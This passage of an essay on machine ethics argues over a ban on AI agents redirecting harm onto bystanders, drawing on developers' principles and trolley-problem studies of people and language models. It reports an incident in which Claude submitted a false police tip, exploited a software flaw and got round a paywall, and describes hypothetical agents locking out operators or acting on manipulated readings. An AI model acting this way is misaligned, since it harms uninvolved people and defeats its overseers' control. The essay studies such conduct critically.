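Intentions also make double effect hard to verify. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The cars behave identically, but only the other car complies with the doctrine. An inspector would have to be able to read a system's intentions at all times, which is impossible if the system is a black box. Asking the system what it intends only helps if it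 reports honestly. The ban is easier to verify because an inspector needs only the predicted effects of each action and can check them against the car's records.

In a world described by 39 formulas, the program also took 1.1 seconds to simulate throwing the switch and another half second to confirm that the death was not a means. Faster computers will have reduced those times. The program's inability to handle uncertainty is a more serious limitation, because it could not have processed even the small table of expected deaths for the verge and the pavement.

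### Would a ban make a general-purpose agent safe?

Unlike a car's software, a general-purpose agent may be able to act in many areas, and D'Alessandro doubts that giving such a system moral prohibitions would make it safe. He distinguishes a moral machine, which follows rules that can plausibly be called ethical, from a safe one, which does not unduly harm people. An abusive chatbot is safe but not moral if the only people who can talk to it are a few researchers who aren't bothered by it. A machine could also follow a respectable moral theory and still be very dangerous.

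His main examples come from deontology, the family of theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Many deontologists think that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. D'Alessandro cites an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that starts from this view. Even a trip to the shops slightly changes when other people conceive children, and so which children are born. All of those people will suffer, and some will harm others. Anyone who acts therefore helps to cause a great many harms, while anyone who does nothing only allows harms to happen. If causing harm is much worse than failing to benefit people, it seems that we should do as little as possible. A machine convinced by a related argument that creating new people is wrong might try to persuade humans to stop having children, or prevent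 them from having any.

These conclusions need much stronger premises than the ban does. The ban covers people toward whom a machine would steer an existing danger, which excludes a child who may be born in fifty years because someone went shopping. Most human deontologists would also take such a conclusion as a sign that they had made a mistake. D'Alessandro replies that we cannot rely on a machine to treat it that way.

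One of his arguments does bear on how to word the ban. Some philosophers think a person should break a rule once now to stop himself from breaking it more often later. Suppose a dam's software predicts that its operators will order it next week to flood a valley where a hundred people live. If it is instructed to minimise the number of uninvolved people it ever endangers, it might flood a hamlet of five today to lower the reservoir, or lock the operators out. If it is instructed never to take an action that endangers uninvolved people, it can wait and refuse the order when it comes. The ban is therefore safer as a filter on the action the machine is about to take than as a quantity to minimise.

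Even in that form, the ban covers only one kind of harm. An agent could obey it while deceiving its users or stealing from them. D'Alessandro is right that the ban would not make a general-purpose agent safe, but a supporter can accept this, just as someone can support a law against drunk driving without thinking it makes roads safe.

### What the developers' own rules say

Developers of language-model agents write principles in ordinary language and use them in training, rather than having the agents follow a formula like *I* + *wU*. The two best-known sets come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both combine limits on what the model itself may do with instructions to weigh consequences.

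Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* that they generally prefer cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate situations. But they also set a few "hard constraints", things Claude should never do. According to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026), the document requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity. A requirement in that form limits Claude's own conduct and does not tell it to stop everyone else by any means available. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes a passage explaining that Claude's ethics should operate within the hard constraints mainly because Anthropic worries that its attempt to give Claude good values will fail. The ban has the same structure, since it first rules out some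 actions and then leaves the agent to judge which remaining action is best.

Claude's treatment of third parties is mostly left to its judgment. Askell and colleagues distinguish Claude's "principals", the people on whose behalf it acts, from others whose interests it should give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation. Giving weight to someone's interests is closer to the weighting rule than to a ban. If Claude were defending a company's website and could save it by diverting an attack onto a clinic's phone line, it would have to consider the patients. But if enough depended on the website, Claude could still decide to divert the attack, unless a hard constraint or some firmer ethical judgment stopped it.

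There is a case for adding the ban to the hard constraints under the document's own criteria. Askell and colleagues think that clear rules make most sense when mistakes would have severe consequences, when individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Steering a lethal danger toward someone seems to meet all three conditions. Manipulation is perhaps the strongest reason for the ban. Under the minimising rule, an attacker could black out one district by sending the agent running the power grid false readings of an imminent national blackout. The larger the invented disaster, the more readily the agent would cut off the district. An agent under the ban would refuse to cut it off, whatever the readings showed. An attacker could still block a genuine rescue by faking the presence of bystanders, but that seems less useful to most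 attackers than being able to direct the harm.

The document also reports Anthropic's finding that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour can have broad effects on how it understands itself. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help, even when this did not benefit the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping. A model trained never to divert a danger might similarly learn that inaction is always safe for it, and then fail to help in emergencies where nobody else was at risk. Developers could reduce that problem by explaining the rule during training, as Anthropic tries to do with its hard constraints, or by enforcing it outside the model, in the software that connects the agent to floodgates and switches.

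OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. It now rests on five values, including harm minimisation, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises minimising harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. That description does not suggest the minimising rule, although the value's name does. It combines limits on conduct, like Anthropic's hard constraints, with consequences to be weighed. Another value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

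It is unclear how this would apply to a diversion. The death of a person on the side track is plainly a foreseeable consequence of switching the trolley. If the model does nothing, it is harder to say whether the five deaths are a consequence of its *actions*, because that depends on the old distinction between doing harm and allowing it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also says agents should carefully control their real-world side effects, which gives them a reason to avoid harming outsiders but does not absolutely prohibit it.

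Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that several principles all support, so they do not teach the model what to do in hard cases. Diverting a danger is a hard case because respect for boundaries and concern for consequences conflict. A worked example about a floodgate or a power grid would settle more than another general statement about harm. Models might still not follow it, since KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that those in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

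## What do people and language models choose?

Developers' written principles do not show what a model would do if it could divert a danger onto someone else, so researchers have begun testing models on trolley cases. Psychologists had already tested people on the same cases for more than two decades. Most people would divert the danger, but the size of the majority depends on how the diversion works, who carries it out and how the researchers word the question.

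### The switch, the loop and the footbridge

The largest international comparison is *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020). It covers 70,000 people who visited a website between June 2017 and March 2019 and judged versions of Thomson's switch, loop and footbridge cases in random order. In each case, a man in blue can save five people from a runaway boxcar, but one person dies as a result.

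Visitors saw two pictures side by side and answered the question "What should the man in blue do?" On average across countries, 81% said he should act in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. Support fell in that order in all 42 countries.

The first figure suggests that most people don't accept a ban on redirecting harm. Four out of five respondents would send the boxcar at the person on the side track, whom it would otherwise have missed. The second figure bears on Thomson's claim that a few extra yards of track cannot make a major moral difference. Most respondents agreed with her, but the nine-point drop means that a minority treated the loop as a reason not to redirect the boxcar.

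The footbridge figure is surprisingly high, since Thomson and Kamm both thought that pushing the man was clearly wrong. The sample may partly explain this. Of the roughly 20,000 visitors who filled in a survey about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that acceptance of such sacrifices has risen over recent decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990.

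Americans were much more willing to accept sacrifice than people in China or Japan, but comparing only these countries exaggerates the difference between East and West, because each is near one end of its own region's range. Support was higher in countries where people can easily make new friends and drop old ones, with a correlation of 0.67 in the switch case. Awad and colleagues suggest that concern for reputation explains this pattern. Earlier experiments found that people have less trust in someone who endorses sacrificing one person for five, and a bad reputation does more harm where friends are hard to replace.

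If they are right, some of the answers reflect what it is safe to say. Manufacturers should also be careful relying on the 81%, because the public might want a car to swerve and still distrust the company that programmed it to. The experiments on trust were about individuals in Western countries, though, so applying them to companies is a guess.

### Forced choices and missing bystanders

The same website, the Moral Machine, was built mainly around self-driving cars. Visitors chose who should die when a car could not avoid a fatal accident. The experiment gathered 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries or regions. Participants strongly preferred to spare people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They had only a weak preference for letting the car stay on course, so on average the number of people mattered far more to them than whether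 the car had to swerve.

In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported that the people they surveyed approved of cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, and wanted others to buy such cars. For themselves, they preferred cars that would protect their passengers at all costs. Gogoll and Müller expected this pattern if owners could choose their cars' settings. But it concerns danger to passengers, whom a sensible ban would not protect from their own car. If the passengers are safe either way, a buyer has much less reason to mind whether her car hits two people in the road or one on the pavement.

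Critics of the Moral Machine object that it forced people to choose one victim or the other. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray also let participants choose to treat the potential victims equally. In two studies, 77% and 61% chose this when the potential victims were a young person and an old one. Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found that people were less outraged by a car that killed at random than by one that deliberately killed members of a particular group.

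But "equally" could mean several things. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) point out in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that a car that ignores age and gender still needs a rule for deciding whom to hit. They asked 102 people about cars with faulty brakes that could kill either a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, or a man or a woman. For each pair, participants could name the victim or choose an impartial rule. The rule offered was either to do nothing, to choose at random or to alternate between the two kinds of victim.

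Participants chose the impartial rule 68% of the time. They chose it most often when it meant doing nothing (76%), and less often when it meant choosing at random (67%) or alternating (61%). Their choices varied even more with who was at risk. About 90% wanted the car to be impartial between a man and a woman, and 74% between a doctor and a homeless person, but only 41% between a child and an elderly person. The 41% is far below Bigman and Gray's figure. Paulo and colleagues think this may be because Bigman and Gray asked directly about equal treatment without specifying what it meant.

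The popularity of doing nothing is not clear support for the ban, even though a car that stays on course redirects no harm. Each accident had one potential victim on either side, so the minimising rule did not favour either option. Someone who told the car to do nothing in these cases might still want it to swerve if three people were ahead and one was off to the side.

The ban also differs from a rule of always doing nothing. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car about to hit a mother and her child. It can swerve one way and kill only the mother, or the other way and kill only the child. If the car did nothing, both would die, but the ban would allow it to swerve because both are already in danger.

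The Moral Machine's pictures also include few clear examples of the uninvolved people whom Hübner and White want to protect. The potential victims are normally inside the car or on a crossing in front of it, and none are sitting outside a café. A pedestrian on the far half of the crossing is clearly uninvolved only on the causal definition. The 40 million decisions are therefore poor evidence about whether people would let a car mount the pavement. The trolley cases share this weakness to some extent, because the person on the side track is still on a railway.

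### A robot at the switch

People might accept a human redirecting harm but object when a machine does it. In 2015 the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues tested this with a story about a runaway mine train, and found that people expected a robot, more than a human, to favour the greater number. But by 2025 Malle and colleagues had run thirteen studies, and concluded that people apply similar standards to humans and robots in trolley-style dilemmas.

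Blame was the exception. Participants blamed a robot more than a human for leaving the switch alone and letting people die, perhaps because they could imagine how hard the decision was for the human. This is a problem for supporters of the ban, because a company whose machine follows the ban and lets four people die could expect less sympathy than a worker who froze.

Other experiments suggest that people hold machines to stricter moral limits than humans in some dilemmas and looser ones in others. In a 2023 study of cases where the victim's body is the means of saving the others, participants were more willing to have a robot sacrifice the victim than to have a human do it. But when the problem was how to share scarce resources, people more often wanted an AI system to choose fairness over the best total outcome than they wanted a human to do so.

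In an experiment for *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 American adults about the people who build the machine, which none of the work above did. The experiment used Malle's story, in which four miners are trapped on a train without brakes or steering. If nobody acts, the train will hit a wall and kill all four. Someone at the scene can switch it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner stationed there.

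Each participant read one of four versions. In the first, a repairman was at the switch. In the second, it was an advanced repair robot. The third added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. The fourth described the same programmed robot but asked whether the engineers should program it to divert the train. All participants judged whether the diversion was permissible and whether it should happen.

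| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot described as programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot similarly, as one would expect from Malle's later studies. Support dropped when the story mentioned engineers. The largest gap, 13.4 points, was between judgments of what the robot should do and what engineers should program it to do. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear by chance in only about one experiment in a thousand.

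Support for the diversion was 7.8 points lower for the engineers than for the repairman, but this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.058). The experiment therefore gives good evidence that reminding people of the programmers changes how they judge a robot, but only borderline evidence that people hold programmers to a stricter standard than a human at the switch.

Participants also explained their answers in a sentence or two. Chen and Xie used a language model to classify 17% of the explanations about the robot as appealing to rules or duties, and 27% of those about the engineers. Familiarity with AI made no detectable difference to people's judgments, so the drop probably does not come from ignorance of how such systems work.

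Chen and Xie offer two explanations. One is that programming turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, the same concern the Victorian judge Stephen had about defining cases of necessity in advance. The other is that people dislike leaving such a decision to a machine at all. Of the participants who judged the programmed robot, 12% objected in their written answers that robots are not moral agents.

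Only the first explanation supports the ban. Someone who thinks no machine should decide who lives will want a human to make that decision, but a driverless car has no human driver to make it, with or without a ban.

Even among participants who judged the engineers, nearly two-thirds wanted them to program the robot to divert the train. The story makes the minimising rule easier to support, because the victim is a miner working on the same railway. Support might be lower if the side rail ran past a school. Chen and Xie also did not tell participants whether the engineers had written an explicit instruction or trained the robot on data. People may be more forgiving of training, since no engineer then directly decides what the robot will do in this emergency.

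Of the 333 people who thought the diversion impermissible, 89 still thought it should happen. They may have answered carelessly, but Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic case the duty to save lives can override the prohibition on killing without cancelling it. German lawyers reach a similar position when they call Welzel's railwayman a wrongdoer whom nobody should punish. A poll with only one question would have counted these people as simply for or against the diversion.

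### What language models answer

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder asked models either to advise somebody facing a realistic dilemma or to answer as a study participant would. Their first study compared the models' answers on 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. According to the preprint, the models included versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

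In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models showed a stronger bias toward inaction than people did. All of them except GPT-4o were also biased toward answering "no", which people were not. Both biases persisted in everyday dilemmas, where people showed neither, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

The bias toward "no" could be dangerous in a control room. Suppose a power company's operator asks a model whether to cut off one district to prevent a general blackout, and it answers no. If she had asked whether to keep the district connected, the same bias might again have led it to answer no, which is the opposite advice. Such a model follows neither the ban nor the minimising rule, though it might look as if it were following the ban whenever the operator asked whether to divert the harm.

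More recent models give a different answer to the standard case. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five frontier models with and without extended reasoning. In one prompt, a trolley was heading for five workers, and a lever would send it toward one. The question was "Should you pull the lever, killing one to save five?" All five models classed pulling it as permissible and labelled their own reasoning utilitarian. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its confidence at only three out of five and described the choice as the lesser of two tragic outcomes.

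A simple bias toward "no" or toward inaction would have produced the verdict that the diversion is impermissible. The newer models may have lost those biases, or the trolley problem may be a special case. It appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model can repeat the usual verdict without being able to reach it in a new emergency with the same structure. The unanimous verdict that a diversion is permissible also does not show that a machine should make it.

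Small changes to a prompt can change a model's answer even in the standard trolley case. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) records 31 responses to trolley prompts from a small model of an older generation. In some, the model said there was no one right answer, while in others it chose firmly. When one prompt used a military setting, the model ordered a soldier to pull the lever. It often gave its confidence as 8 whether or not it had made a choice, so its stated confidence was a poor guide to how settled its answer was.

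Oh and Demberg studied this problem more generally in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025). They found that just relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgments, and concluded that earlier findings about those judgments "cannot be upheld".

That criticism is directly relevant to attempts to repeat the Moral Machine with models. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* gave each of four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2) up to 50,000 random accidents and asked it to pick "Case 1" or "Case 2". The researchers estimated how much each feature of an accident changed the probability that a model would spare a group. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* extended the method to newer GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models, and measured nine preferences, including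 those for larger groups and for inaction. Averaging over thousands of accidents removes much of the noise, but not a bias that comes from the "Case 1" and "Case 2" labels.

Researchers also have to decide what to do when a model will not choose. Llama 2 gave a clear answer to only about 80% of the accidents, while PaLM 2 answered almost all of them. For *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, researchers gave ChatGPT and Claude's Sonnet model the exact questions people had answered in earlier studies. When a model replied that an AI has no moral preferences, the researchers told it to pick an option anyway. This yields a full set of answers, but some of them the model would not have given to an ordinary user.

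*CORDA* (2026), a benchmark for moral reasoning, instead scores a refusal as if the model had chosen to do nothing. That is surely right for an agent in charge of a switch, because the trolley stays on its course if the agent refuses, but it is misleading for a chatbot giving advice, since the person who asked can still decide for herself. The same refusal can therefore count as support for the ban in one study and be left out of another.

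*CORDA* also contains a prompt that comes close to testing the ban. It describes the footbridge case and gives the model a ranked list of rules to follow strictly. Like the ban, the list sets a limit before any calculation. It prohibits direct physical harm to humans, then calls for minimising the number of people harmed. Pushing the man plainly breaks the prohibition, but throwing a switch is much less clearly "direct" harm, so a model could follow every rule and still divert a trolley toward someone. A developer who wanted a ban would have to state that it covers redirecting a danger.

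### From answers to actions

These researchers all asked models for an answer, but none gave a model control over anything. Even in *CORDA*, where the model outputs a line of code naming an action, the action is never carried out. An agent in a real emergency would first have to notice from its readings that it faced a dilemma, then find out who was in danger and work out what each command would do. It could also look for a way to save everybody, which the prompts exclude.

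People's answers are also an imperfect guide to their actions. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), by Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets, compared the two. Participants believed that five mice were about to receive an electric shock and that they could redirect it to a single mouse. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict their actions well. The gap may be no smaller for language models.

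Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, shows how models can affect outsiders when they do act. In July the company had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about one of them. The site marked the tip as spam and did not forward it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. In other cases Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic judged that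 the cases had minimal impact. In each case Claude created new problems for people uninvolved in its task rather than redirecting an existing danger, so a ban on redirecting harm would not have covered them.

A more direct test would put an agent in a simulated control room with working floodgates and a stream of readings, without telling it that it faced a dilemma. Researchers could run each emergency twice, first with the larger group in the water's path and the smaller group safe, then with the positions reversed. An agent that minimised deaths would redirect the water only in the first version, while one that obeyed the ban would leave the gates alone in both. An agent whose commands changed with the names of the gates would be following neither rule.

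### Can opinion settle the rule?

A regulator that adopted the majority preferences in the Moral Machine would have cars save the larger group, but it would also have them favour people of high social status over people of low status, the fit over the unfit, and women over men. German and European rules forbid cars to weigh people by such characteristics. A regulator that accepts the preference for saving more people but rejects the preference for status needs a reason from outside the survey for treating them differently.

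Surveys can still correct claims about what everyone thinks. Foot, Thomson and Kamm all argued from judgments about particular cases, which they expected most readers to share. The 81% in the switch case suggests they were right to treat that judgment as common. It doesn't refute Thomson's later view, since she knew she was rejecting a popular opinion. The 51% in the footbridge case is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks pushing the man is obviously wrong, though a more representative sample might be less willing to push him.

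The drop in support when Chen and Xie mentioned engineers shows the limits of this evidence most clearly. If it matters morally that somebody chooses a machine's rule in advance, the participants who read about engineers had a relevant fact that the others lacked, and regulators should give more weight to their judgments. Otherwise, the mention of engineers merely distracted them, much as Unger thought the grouping of people in a trolley case distracts us. We have to decide whether choosing in advance makes a moral difference before we can interpret the percentages, and only the arguments about rules and policies can help with that.

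Public opinion matters more to the question of who should decide. People who walk near self-driving cars will bear the risks of whichever rule governs the cars, so a legislature has good reason to ask what they would accept. It would learn more by asking about harm diverted onto a pedestrian on the pavement than onto a worker on a railway, and by letting people answer that diverting the harm is permissible but that machines should not do it.

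Models' answers have less authority, because the models learned from what people wrote. When five models agree about the trolley problem, their answers are not independent, since all five were probably trained on the same philosophers' work. Their answers are still useful to engineers, because they can show how reliably a model would apply a ban. If relabelling two options can change a model's choice, a developer who wants a ban should not rely on the model alone to apply it.
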